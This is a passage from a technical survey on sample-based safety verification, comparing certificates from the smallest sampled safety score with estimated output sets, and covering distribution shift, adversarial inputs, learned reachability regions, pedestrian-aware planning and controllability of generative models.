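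Two further experiments used other networks, with ε = 0.1 and 291 samples each. One network is small and has two inputs. The other, from Anderson and Sojoudi's 2020 paper, has five inputs and two hidden layers. The experiment on this network used ellipses instead of discs, with fixed proportions that match the spread of the sampled outputs in each direction.

| Experiment | Shape | Level at λ = 0 | Small weight on size | Large weight on size |
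|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Disc | 0.0058 | 0.0054 (λ = 1) | −0.0061 (λ = 100) |
| Two-input network | Disc | 0.423 | 0.419 (λ = 0.001) | −1.107 (λ = 1) |
| Five-input network | Ellipse | 42.719 | 42.710 (λ = 0.0001) | 42.479 (λ = 1) |

The ellipses certified the network at every weight, but this is weak evidence that matching the shape to the data solves the problem. Raising the weight from zero to its largest value lowered the level by 0.24, while the safety boundary was more than 42 away, so a poorly fitting disc might have passed too. Anderson and Sojoudi warn that the loss can be larger when the shape isn't aligned with the data. They also count only three parameters for the ellipse, although its proportions come from the same 291 samples. Estimating the proportions from separate data would make the guarantee sound.

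When the safe set was a strip, with y₁ between −0.05 and 0, Anderson and Sojoudi fitted one disc for each boundary and took the overlap. The overlap was looser with λ = 100 than with λ = 1, although a larger λ, the weight on size, makes each disc smaller. A simple case suggests why. Suppose the outputs lie on a line of length 2 halfway between the two boundaries. With a very large λ, both discs are the smallest disc around the line, so their overlap is the whole disc, with an area of 3.14. With a smaller λ, the discs are larger and their centres lie on opposite sides of the line. If each centre is 0.75 from the line, the overlap is a thin lens with an area of 1.40.

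### Which shapes, safe sets and objectives cause the problem

Anderson and Sojoudi's conclusion holds when a single ball or ellipsoid, fitted for size alone, overshoots the output set by more than the safety margin. It doesn't hold for output set estimation in general, because if every output is safe, the exact output set certifies the system, and so does any estimate that overshoots by less than the margin.

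An engineer who knows the safe set before fitting can also choose a shape that doesn't overshoot. If the shape is a polygon whose sides have fixed directions, and one side is parallel to the safety boundary, then the tightest such polygon has a sampled output on that side. Its lowest safety level is therefore the smallest sampled safety level. This is why the axis-aligned box did well in the first version of the triangle example, and a box turned by 45 degrees would do equally well in the second.

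Another option is to keep the smallest disc but cut off the part that prevents certification. The program fits the disc and, at the same time, finds m, the smallest safety level among the samples. The estimate is the part of the disc where the safety level is at least m. For the triangle, this is the upper half of the disc, which has an area of 1.57 and a lowest safety level of 0.5. It is smaller than the disc, the ellipse and the box, and it certifies the network by the full margin.

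Cutting the disc adds only one parameter. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the simple formula requires 311 samples instead of 291. The program stays convex, there is no λ to choose, and no set that contains all the samples can have a higher minimum level. The trade-off between safety and size in the controller experiment therefore comes from requiring a whole disc. A whole disc can still be necessary, for example if a route planner accepts only discs as regions to avoid.

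Adding a safety term is harder for an ellipsoid that can change its proportions. In the form that Devonport and Arcak use, averaging the parameters of two ellipses that both just fit inside a half-plane can give an ellipse that crosses the half-plane's boundary. Constraining the safety level therefore makes the program non-convex. Cutting the ellipsoid avoids this problem because m is a separate parameter.

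Whether an estimate can certify safety also depends on the shape of the safe set. If the safe set is a half-space, using a convex estimate does no harm as long as the face nearest the boundary is parallel to it. But the drone from the previous section, which circles a mast, is safe as long as it doesn't hit the mast. Any convex set around its path contains the mast, so no convex estimate can certify the flight. The grid cells and merging bumps of Dietrich and colleagues can leave the middle empty, but the cells have to be small enough to fit between the flight path and the mast. Cells 20 metres wide, like those in their drone example, could easily cover both.

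More recent estimators keep the same objective. The 2025 and 2026 programs of Dietrich and colleagues still minimise a stand-in for volume. Pantazis and Chong let the program leave out some trajectories, but the penalty depends only on how far a trajectory falls outside the sets, not on whether it is safe. Their method therefore tends to drop unsafe outputs far from the others and keep unsafe outputs close to most of the outputs. Either approach could add a cut at the smallest sampled safety level, which would add one parameter or slightly increase the number of influential samples.

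### The same comparison on moving systems

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) compares the two approaches while a system is running. Both methods observe the first part of a run and predict whether the rest will meet a requirement written in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for requirements that involve time. The direct method calibrates one score per run, the predicted safety level minus the actual one. The indirect method calibrates a ball around the predicted state at each future moment and takes the lowest safety level over all the balls.

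Both methods were tested on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 750 metres for the next 200 time steps, or two seconds, with a tolerated failure rate of 5%. The experiment used 5,680 calibration flights and 100 test flights. Neither method certified a flight that went on to violate the requirement, but the indirect method gave lower estimates of the safety level.

Altitude is a single number, so each ball was an interval, and the loss can't come from a poorly chosen shape. One cause is that the indirect method has to cover 200 moments at once. It allowed each interval a failure rate of only 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 calibration flights under the conformal ranking rule. The direct method could work with 19. Lindemann and colleagues had only 200 calibration runs in a driving simulator, and there they used the direct method alone.

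The other cause is that an interval guards against errors on both sides, even though an aircraft that flies higher than predicted is in no danger. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, tested this indirectly. They used one score for all future moments, the largest prediction error after scaling, to avoid splitting the failure rate. They compared balls around the predicted states with one-sided bounds on the safety level of each requirement. In an F-16 example with an 80% target, both versions were more cautious than the direct method, and the balls were the more cautious of the two. Since the example again involved only altitude, the difference between the two versions came from guarding against the harmless side.

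The indirect methods have an advantage when a system fails the test. Suppose that whenever either of two quantities drops below zero, both must return to zero or more within three seconds. From an overall score of −1, the controller can tell that the system broke the rule, but not which quantity was responsible or when. Separate bounds for each quantity and moment provide this information, which the controller can use to change its plan. Zhao and colleagues' one-sided bounds keep this advantage without requiring a search over a ball for the least safe state, so they are faster to compute during a run when the safety level is not a convex function of the state.

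## Inputs that differ from the sampled ones

Both approaches rely on independent samples from the distribution that new inputs will follow. If the samples are not independent or the distribution changes, the stated ε and δ may be wrong by any amount. Anderson and Sojoudi note that the distribution can change during sampling as well as between testing and use.

### Correlated samples

Suppose an aircraft taxis along a runway 12 times, and an engineer records 100 positions in each run. In 5% of runs, a dirty camera lens makes every position unsafe. The engineer has only 12 independent samples, one per run. The system passes the smallest-score test whenever the lens is clean in all 12 runs, which has probability 0.95^12, or 54%. If all 1,200 positions were independent, a system that is unsafe 5% of the time would practically never pass.

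Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, had a milder version of this problem with data from NASA flights of a scale-model airliner. They wanted a band that would contain the aircraft's lift coefficient, given its angle to the oncoming air. Twelve flights supplied 36,006 measurements, and neighbouring ones were closely related, so they fitted the band to 1,350 measurements picked at random. This largely removes the link between neighbours, but the guarantee still applies only to those 12 flights. The band missed 1.4% of the other measurements from the 12 flights and 1.9% of measurements from four further flights. Both are below the guaranteed limit of 3.2%, though the theorem covers only the first.

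### A finite list of distributions

When the distribution shifts after the test, the engineer has to assume some link between the old distribution and the new one. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025) points out that provable guarantees are extremely hard to obtain without such a link.

In the simplest case, the engineer knows that the inputs will follow one of q distributions, perhaps one for each type of weather, but not which one. Anderson and Sojoudi draw a separate sample from each distribution, fit a cover to each sample with failure probability δ/q, and take the union of the covers. Whichever distribution applies, the union contains the cover for that distribution, so it contains a new output with probability at least 1 − ε. The same holds for any mixture of the listed distributions. The lowest safety level in the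 union is the lowest of the q separate levels, so an engineer who only wants a certificate can report that number.

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.00001, the smallest-score test needs 1,146 samples for one distribution. For ten distributions, it needs 1,375 from each, or 13,750 in total. Almost all of the increase comes from sampling from ten distributions, since dividing δ by ten adds only 229 samples per distribution. The division is necessary if conditions can change from day to day, because all ten guarantees must hold. If a single unknown distribution applies throughout, 1,146 samples from each are enough, because only the guarantee for that distribution has to hold.

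### Shifts of limited size

An engineer who can't list the possible distributions may still be able to limit how far the distribution will move. The Wasserstein distance measures this movement. If we picture a distribution as a pile of sand, the Wasserstein distance to another distribution is the smallest average distance that the sand has to travel to form the second pile. Formally,

W(P, P′) = inf E[d(Y, Y′)],

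where Y has distribution P, Y′ has distribution P′, d is the distance between them, and the infimum is over all ways of pairing the two. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) describes a limit on this distance as a "transportation budget". A budget of 2 centimetres lets every output move by 2 centimetres, but it also lets one output in a hundred move by 2 metres.

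Pantazis and Chong use this distance to extend the guarantee for their fitted sets. If the distribution of trajectories moves by at most μ, then with confidence 1 − δ, a new trajectory leaves the sets with probability at most

ε̄ + μ/R.

The engineer chooses the distance R. The first term, ε̄, bounds the probability that moving a trajectory from the original distribution by up to R could take it outside the sets. The result comes from a theorem of Campi and colleagues, and its proof is short. The average movement is at most μ, so at most a fraction μ/R of the probability can move further than R. Any trajectory that moves R or less and ends up outside the sets is already included in ε̄.

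A larger R reduces μ/R but raises ε̄, because more of the sampled trajectories come within R of leaving the sets. Campi and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with the convex hull of 500 random points in a disc of radius 1 and a budget of μ = 0.001. They tried 30 values of R, which multiplies the failure probability by 30, so they gave each value a thirtieth of the total δ of 0.001. The best value, 0.023, gave a bound of 20.9% on the probability that a new point falls outside the hull. They then constructed two shifted distributions within the budget, for which this probability was 7.2% and 11.8%. The worst shift within the budget therefore gives a probability between 11.8% and 20.9%.

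Pantazis and Chong tested their bound on 3,000 trajectories whose starting states and noise were slightly off-centre and about 5% more spread out than in the original sample. Setting μ = 0.0243 covered this shift, and the measured miss rate stayed below the bound for balls, ellipsoids and zonotopes. However, the guarantee weakens quickly, because keeping the second term at 5% requires an R of 20 times μ, about 0.49 here, and every sampled trajectory within that distance of leaving the sets then counts towards ε̄. Pantazis and Chong acknowledge that the second term can become large when the distributions differ significantly.

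The budget applies to outputs, but engineers often know more about the inputs. If the system stretches distances by at most a factor of L, an input shift of μ shifts the output by at most Lμ, though L is again hard to determine for a neural network.

The same argument works for a single score. Let m be the smallest sampled safety level, and suppose the distribution of safety levels moves by at most μ. A new output can be unsafe only if its level was below m before the shift or fell by more than m because of it, so

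P(unsafe) ≤ ε + μ/m.

The two classifiers described earlier both labelled 1,146 noisy pictures correctly, but the smallest margin was 10 for the first and 0.01 for the second. For a shift of μ = 0.1 in the margins, the first is still certified to fail at most 2% of the time, while the bound on the second's failure rate exceeds 100%.

A limit on how far any score can move is more useful than a limit on how far scores move on average. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that if no score moves by more than η, the engineer can move the threshold by η and keep the same ε and δ. In the smallest-score test, the engineer then reports m − η. If a further fraction ρ of the scores can move by any amount, the engineer also has to run the test at ε − ρ. For ε = 0.01 and ρ = 0.005, this raises the number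 of samples from 1,146 to 2,297.

Long and colleagues tried this on an image classifier that returns a set of possible labels. They calibrated it on 1,000 clean photographs and tested it on corrupted ones, aiming to include the correct label 90% of the time. Without correction, coverage under Gaussian noise fell from 87% at the mildest level to 50% at the strongest. With η = 0.002 and ρ = 0.02, the corrected method kept its guarantee at the two mildest levels of noise, blur and fog, but not at the strongest levels, where the shift was larger than the correction allowed for. They chose the correction to suit the mildest corruption, but an engineer who hasn't seen any shifted inputs would have to guess it.

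### An adversary who picks the input

In Anderson and Sojoudi's MNIST example from the first section, an adversary allowed to change every pixel by about 0.07 can typically cause an error. But for random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, the average certified margin at ε = 0.001 is well above zero.

A linear classifier shows how both statements can be true of the same picture. Suppose the margin depends equally on all 784 pixels and falls to zero when every pixel is lowered by 0.07. The adversary lowers them all by that amount. Random noise raises some pixels and lowers others, so most of its effect cancels out. To cause an error, it must lower the pixels by at least 0.07 on average. If each pixel's noise is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, an average that low is about 34 standard deviations from the expected value of zero and has a probability below 10⁻⁸³. Harmful inputs therefore exist inside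 the noise region, but no feasible number of random samples would find one.

The effect depends on how many pixels matter. If the margin depended equally on ten pixels, the probability of an error would be 0.0016%, which would still pass at ε = 0.001. If it depended on one pixel, the probability would be 15%. Real networks aren't linear and don't weigh pixels equally, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of any particular network's failure rate.

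If the adversary can only make small changes to a randomly drawn case, the engineer can include those changes in the test. The robust version of Pantazis and Chong's program penalizes sets that leave out any trajectory the adversary could produce from a sampled one. A sampled trajectory now counts as leaving the sets or touching their boundary if at least one perturbed version of it does, and the resulting bound applies to the probability that an adversary could push a new trajectory out. In the simulations described earlier, the adversary could shift each coordinate by up to 0.03. The sets were convex, so it was enough to check the four corners of a small square around each state.

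Campi and colleagues applied the same idea to the flight data, with perturbations that represented differences between flights instead of an attack. The bound on the probability that a perturbed measurement would fall outside the original band was 12.0%. A band fitted to perturbed measurements was 18% wider, and its bound was 2.9%.

To certify safety from one score, the engineer replaces each sampled safety level with the lowest level that the adversary can reach from that input. The number of samples stays the same, but each sample requires a worst-case search, as in the method of Blohm and colleagues. Neither repair helps against an adversary who can submit any input, because the engineer then needs the worst-case level r*.

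### Changing the system after the test

A certificate applies only to the system the engineer tested. If the engineer retrains a network on the pictures it got wrong and then tests it on the same pictures, a perfect score may only show that it has memorised them. Choosing among finished systems is less of a problem, because the probability of wrongly certifying at least one is at most δ times the number of systems. If an engineer tests 100 networks that all fail slightly more than 1% of the time, the probability of certifying at least one at ε = 0.01 is at most 0.1% with δ = 0.00001. With δ = 0.05 and separate samples for each network, at least one would almost certainly be certified.

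Changing only the controller can change a system's outputs. Huang and colleagues studied this with a simulated five-state linear system, aiming for sets that contain the whole trajectory at least 95% of the time. Two of their methods calibrated the sets directly on observed states, one using a fitted model of the system and one without a model. A third method used the model to forecast each trajectory from its starting state and control inputs, then calibrated only the forecast error. Its sets contain every forecast possible from the permitted starting states and inputs, plus a margin for the error. The table shows how often each method's sets contained new trajectories.

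| New trajectories | Forecast error | States, with model | States, without model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conditions | 100% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| Starts at the corners of the permitted region | 99.98% | 62.1% | 73.8% |
| Feedback controller | 100% | 97.0% | 83.0% |
| Corner start and extreme constant input | 100% | 66.7% | 11.3% |

The third method still worked with a new controller because the controller changes which forecasts occur, and the method's sets already include all of them. The controller affects the forecast error only through inaccuracies in the model. However, the method's sets had about six times the volume of the others. To guarantee the result for any permitted controller, the engineer also needs a limit on the model's error and must enlarge the margin by twice that limit. The method doesn't cover a change in the noise.

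### The cost to a set and to a score

When the engineer knows the size of a shift but not its direction, an estimated set has to grow in every direction. Extending a ball of radius 1 by 0.1 multiplies its volume by 2.6 in ten dimensions. If the safety level is the distance to a flat boundary, a shift of 0.1 lowers both the smallest score and the lowest safety level in the ball by 0.1. Both approaches therefore lose the same amount of certified safety, but the extra volume is a further drawback for an engineer who wants to know where the outputs are.

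The score has a clearer advantage when a shift doesn't affect safety. If worn brakes let the taxiing aircraft roll 3 metres further along the runway without changing its distance from the centreline, the certificate still holds, but a region meant to contain the aircraft has to extend 3 metres further. The same applies to a finite list of distributions. Suppose the outputs occupy different parts of the safe set under nine types of weather and come close to its boundary only under a tenth. All ten covers add to the union, but the certified level depends only on the tenth.

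## Which approach suits which task

The choice between a certificate and an estimated set depends mainly on whether the safe set is known when the engineer draws the samples. If it is, a certificate is enough. If it will only be known later, for example once a robot has chosen its path, the engineer needs an estimated set.

### One safe set

A region that contains every sampled output also contains the least safe one, so the region's lowest safety level can't be above the smallest sampled score. When the safe set is fixed, fitting a region therefore requires extra samples and gives no extra assurance. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.00001, the smallest-score test takes 1,146 runs in any dimension.

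The SAVER toolbox of Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues is designed for this task. Given a set, a required probability and sampled outputs, it checks whether an output lies in the set with that probability and, if not, calculates how far the boundary must move outwards. It offers the smallest-score test and a method based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. For the digit classifier, the smallest-score test needed 1,251 noisy pictures and the other method needed 38,005.

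The larger sample is wasteful if only one boundary matters, but it estimates the probability for every position of the boundary at once. An airport that hasn't decided how wide a strip to keep clear can therefore choose the width after seeing the results. For the taxiing aircraft, 90% of the second method's 381 runs ended within about 1.9 metres of the centreline. The estimate may be off by up to ten percentage points in either direction, so the guarantee at that width is only 80%.

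### A list of safe sets

Now suppose that 1,000 airports have different rules about where the aircraft may stop, and the engineer has all the rules before sampling. If the aircraft breaks a particular rule with probability above ε, the chance that N runs all obey it is below (1 − ε)^N. With m rules, the chance that at least one such rule passes is at most m(1 − ε)^N. To keep this at or below δ, the engineer needs

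N ≥ ln(m/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.00001 and m = 1,000, this gives 1,833 runs. The engineer checks the same runs against every rule and certifies each rule that no run breaks. Ten times as many rules would require only 229 more runs, and a million rules would require 2,521 runs in total.

If the engineer will issue certificates only when all 1,000 rules pass, 1,146 runs are still enough, because the engineer can score each run by the rule it comes closest to breaking, which turns the list into a single safe set. To be able to certify some airports and reject others, the engineer needs 687 more runs, or 1,833 in total. The extra runs also make each certificate harder to get. An aircraft that breaks a rule once in a thousand runs has a 32% chance of passing with 1,146 runs, but only 16% with 1,833.

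Each certificate has its own ε, so the certificates do not guarantee safety when the choice from the list depends on the situation. Suppose a car stores 1,000 manoeuvres, each of which would cause a collision in 1% of traffic scenes, and looks at the scene before choosing one. The failures could together cover every scene, since 100 manoeuvres that fail in different scenes would be enough. A bad selection rule could then pick a colliding manoeuvre every time.

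### Safe sets chosen later

A choice that depends on the sample can also invalidate a certificate. Suppose a pedestrian crossing a square is equally likely to end up in any of 50 lanes, and a robot needs a lane with a risk of at most 1%. Every lane has a risk of 2%, so none is acceptable. If the engineer names one lane and then observes 100 pedestrians, there is about a 13% chance that the lane will be empty and wrongly pass. If the robot instead chooses a lane after seeing the sample, it will almost always find an empty one that wrongly passes, because six or seven of the 50 are empty on average.

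With 50 lanes, the engineer can list them all and draw 1,535 samples. But a robot that can follow any curve has infinitely many possible safe sets, too many to list.

A validated cover solves this problem because it certifies every safe set that contains it, no matter when or why someone chose that set. A single δ is enough for all these later questions. In the square, a region that contains 99% of pedestrians must include all 50 lanes, so the robot would correctly find no lane free.

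The choice between a list and a cover rarely depends on the number of samples. The smallest ball in ten dimensions takes about 3,100 samples at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.00001, and a list would need more than 300 million safe sets to require as many. The main drawback of a cover is its looseness, since it gives no answer about a safe set that cuts into it. A cover is therefore a poor choice when the engineer could have listed the safe sets, but a reasonable one when no list is possible.

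### Planning around pedestrians

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) describes how to plan a path for a robot moving among pedestrians. A neural network forecasts each pedestrian's position at each future time step. On a separate calibration sample, Lindemann and colleagues measure the largest forecast error among the pedestrians at each step, then use conformal prediction to choose a radius for that step. The planner keeps the robot at least that radius plus a safety distance away from each forecast position.

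If every pedestrian stays inside the circles, every path that obeys this rule is safe, however the planner chose it. The guarantee applies to all permitted paths at once, so the problem of the car with 1,000 manoeuvres does not arise.

The first test simulated three pedestrians over 20 time steps, with 2,000 calibration runs and a permitted failure rate of 5% for the whole run, or 0.25% per step. In 498 of 500 new runs, the pedestrians stayed inside their circles at every step. The circles grow with the length of the forecast, so a robot that plans its whole path at the start must make wide detours. When the robot updated its forecasts and plan at every step, the average penalty for its path, which increased with speed, fell from 414 to 367. The guarantee still holds with replanning, as long as a permitted path exists at every step.

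This condition can fail if the circles leave no way through. In the second test, a simulated car crossed a junction with four pedestrians, and planning the entire 30-second run at once had no solution. The car instead looked five seconds ahead and made a new plan every half second. Lindemann and colleagues made three compromises in this test:

- They divided the 5% among 30 steps, although the run had 60, because they had only 1,500 calibration runs. By the conformal ranking rule, 1,199 runs would have been enough for all 60 steps, with the largest error as the radius.
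- For each length of forecast, they used the smallest radius from any point in the run.
- They let the car enter the circles, at a penalty, when no path avoided them.

The theorem does not cover the resulting planner, but a direct test needs only the count of failures in the test runs. The car broke the safety distance in one of 100 runs, so with 95% confidence, the finished planner fails in at most about 4.7% of runs. Both approaches are useful here because the circles let the planner find a path and the failure count checks the whole system after the engineer has made every practical adjustment.

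Both results assume that the pedestrians ignore the car. If people step back when the car approaches, a new planner changes the distribution that the engineer sampled. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, calls this an endogenous distribution shift and recalibrates the regions repeatedly as the controller adapts. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) also alternates between updating the planner and adjusting the regions, and it bounds how far each update can shift the pedestrians' behaviour. Both papers give conditions under which the process converges. *When Environments Shift* (2026) also considers changes in traffic density and visibility, which can occur even if the planner stays the same.

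### Correcting a learned safe region

Engineers often want to know which starting states are safe for a controlled vehicle. The backward reachable tube is the set of states from which the vehicle will hit an obstacle whatever the controller does, and every state outside it is safe. Computing the tube on a grid becomes impractical beyond about five state variables. DeepReach instead trains a neural network to give each state a value that should be positive only if the state is safe. The network's values contain errors, so some states with positive values lead to crashes.

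*Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (Lin and Bansal, 2022) uses sampled runs to correct the region that a network marks as safe. The method draws starting states from the whole range under study, whether or not the network marks them as safe, and simulates the learned controller from each one. Among the states that led to a crash, it finds the one with the highest network value, removes all states at or below that value, and draws a new batch from what remains. It stops when a batch produces no crashes, usually after three or four rounds. If the network marked too few states as safe, the final region can be larger than the original one.

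This method combines both approaches. The network produces a set, the crashes are used to move its boundary, and the engineer draws the last batch after the region is fixed, so that batch tests the region directly. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻¹⁶, Lin and Bansal used 75,683 states per batch, while the exact one-parameter formula requires 36,823. The failure probabilities of the rounds add up, but δ is so small that this has no practical effect.

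In a problem with three cars and nine state variables, the correction removed 26% of the region that the network had marked as safe. Of a million new states from the remaining region, five were unsafe. In another example, the network for one car was deliberately undertrained, and its errors were concentrated around one heading. The correction shrank the region for every heading because it applied the same threshold everywhere. Lin and Bansal then trained a second network to predict how badly each state would turn out and divided the states into ten groups by this prediction. Correcting each group separately enlarged the certified region by 35%.

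A single crash with a high network value can still remove a large part of the region. In their 2023 paper, Lin and Bansal therefore accept some crashes and calculate a weaker guarantee from how many there are. The bound is valid as a holdout test, as explained earlier. In the three-car problem, lowering the guaranteed safety from 99.999% to 99.974% increased the volume of the certified region from 0.56 to 0.81. They also retrained the network on simulated outcomes. For a rocket that had to land without entering forbidden zones, the original network gave no region that met a 99.99% requirement, while the retrained network gave one with a volume of 0.19.

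Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, add a second correction while the system is running. Their example is a two-drone race with twelve state variables. Before the race, they simulate paths from pairs of nearby starting states and record how far apart the paths in each pair drift. They subtract an allowance for this drift from the safety margins to obtain a cautious global region. If the drone leaves that region, the program finds the nearest point on the region's boundary and samples states from a ball around that point. If any samples fail, it shrinks the ball to exclude them and samples again, until a new batch has no failures. The drone uses its learned controller inside the global region or the final ball, and a slower, model-based controller elsewhere.

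Across 500 starting conditions, this combination succeeded more often than every alternative tested, including the learned controller alone. Speed remains a problem, since the average control step took 126 milliseconds and the drone needs a new command every 100.

The certificates are weak, partly because Smith and colleagues chose ε = 0.1 so that each check would need only 158 samples. The global certificate is weaker still because it relies on all 30 time steps, but the 10% limit on drift applies to each step separately. If we treat the 30 limits as one scenario program with 30 parameters, the same samples guarantee only that the failure rate is at most about 30%.

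The local certificate also depends on the sampling distribution. It applies to a state drawn uniformly from the ball, but the drone does not reach states uniformly at random. If the failures are concentrated in the part of the ball that the drone usually flies through, it will fail much more than 10% of the time. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their ε values don't bound the failure rate during a race, and they use the certificates only to decide when to trust the learned controller.

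### Attributes of generated text and images

Estimating the set of raw outputs of an image generator would seldom be useful. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers. The smallest ball around a sample of such pictures has 196,609 parameters, so at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.00001 the simple formula requires about 39 million pictures. The distance between two raw outputs also has little to do with how much they differ in meaning. Moving an object slightly sideways in a picture can change thousands of pixel values, while adding the word "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning.

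Text poses a further problem because its possible outputs are separate points. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows about 10⁹⁴ different replies of 20 tokens. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, argue that a continuous region around such points is too large to be informative.

They therefore measure one attribute of each output and estimate which values it can take. For language models, the attributes are a text's formality, a string's length, the average length of its words, and whether a number is even or odd. For image generators, they are the number of objects, an object's position and the colour saturation. If the attribute is continuous, such as formality on a scale from 0 to 1, they divide its range into N bins. They then sample prompts, run the model and record which bins the outputs fall into.

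A bin with probability at least p stays empty in all m samples with probability at most (1 − p)^m. To find every such bin with confidence 1 − δ, they require

m ≥ ln(N/δ) / ln(1/(1 − p)),

and at least as many samples as bins. This is the formula for a list of safe sets, with bins instead of safe sets and p instead of ε. Ten bins for formality, with p and δ both 0.05, need 104 outputs. In a check on Gemma3-4B, a small language model from Google, about 40 would have been enough.

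A bin with no samples may still contain up to 5% of the outputs, and prompts unlike the sampled ones may produce outputs in it more often. Finding rarer values takes a smaller p and many more samples. Cheng and colleagues' example about toxic text uses p = 0.001, eight bins and δ = 0.05. They give a sample size of 2,204, but their formula gives 5,073.

Cheng and colleagues also test whether a user can obtain a given value regardless of how the conversation began. They repeat the estimate for many random openings and keep only the values that appear for all of them. They call a model controllable if the remaining values cover the whole range. On formality, none of three small models was controllable with instructions and feedback alone. With five worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

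A model can have a low failure rate and still be unable to give some users what they ask for. SmolLM3-3B was highly accurate on average when users asked for an even or an odd number, yet it was not controllable. For example, suppose a model always gives an odd number after three of 60 equally common openings and follows the request after the other 57. If half the requests are for even numbers, its overall accuracy is 97.5%, but users who start with one of those three openings can never get an even number.

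However, the test is stricter than the definition behind it. Cheng and colleagues look for values that a user can reach from at least 90% of openings, but their estimate drops a value if it can't be reached from even one sampled opening. With their settings, the formula requires at least 57 openings. With 57, the estimate would keep a value reachable from 95% of openings only about 5% of the time, although the paper states that it never wrongly drops a value. The result for SmolLM3-3B therefore shows that at least one opening blocked one of the two answers, not that more than 10% of openings did.

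A model can produce every value and still not produce the one the user requested. The image generators FLUX-s and SDXL produced the full range of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. Someone choosing a model needs to know both which values it can produce and how often it produces the one requested.

If all that matters is whether an output is safe, Cheng and colleagues suggest using just two bins, safe and unsafe. Their method is then almost the same as the pass/fail test. For p = 0.01 and δ = 0.00001, it needs 1,215 samples, compared with 1,146 for the pass/fail test, because it also allows for the chance that no sample lands in the safe bin.

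### Approaches by task

The guarantees in this table hold with confidence 1 − δ, except the one for planning, which is an average over possible calibration samples.

| Task | Suitable approach | Guarantee | Main risk of misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One safe set, fixed before sampling | Smallest sampled score | A new output is safe with probability at least 1 − ε | Relying on it against an adversary |
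| A list of m safe sets | One sample scored against every set, with δ/m for each | Each certified set contains a new output with probability at least 1 − ε | Assuming that one ε covers all the certified sets together |
| One safe set with an adjustable boundary | Estimate of the whole distribution of scores | The estimated probability is within the stated error at every position of the boundary | Forgetting to subtract the error |
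| Planning around pedestrians | A region for each pedestrian and time step | All pedestrians stay in their regions throughout a run with probability at least 1 − ε | Assuming that pedestrians do not react to the robot |
| Learned region of safe starting states | Shrinking the region until a fresh sample has no failures | A state drawn at random from the region is safe with probability at least 1 − ε | Applying ε to the states that the system actually visits |
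| Attributes of generated text or images | Reachable set divided into bins | The sample includes every bin with probability at least p | Treating an empty bin as impossible |
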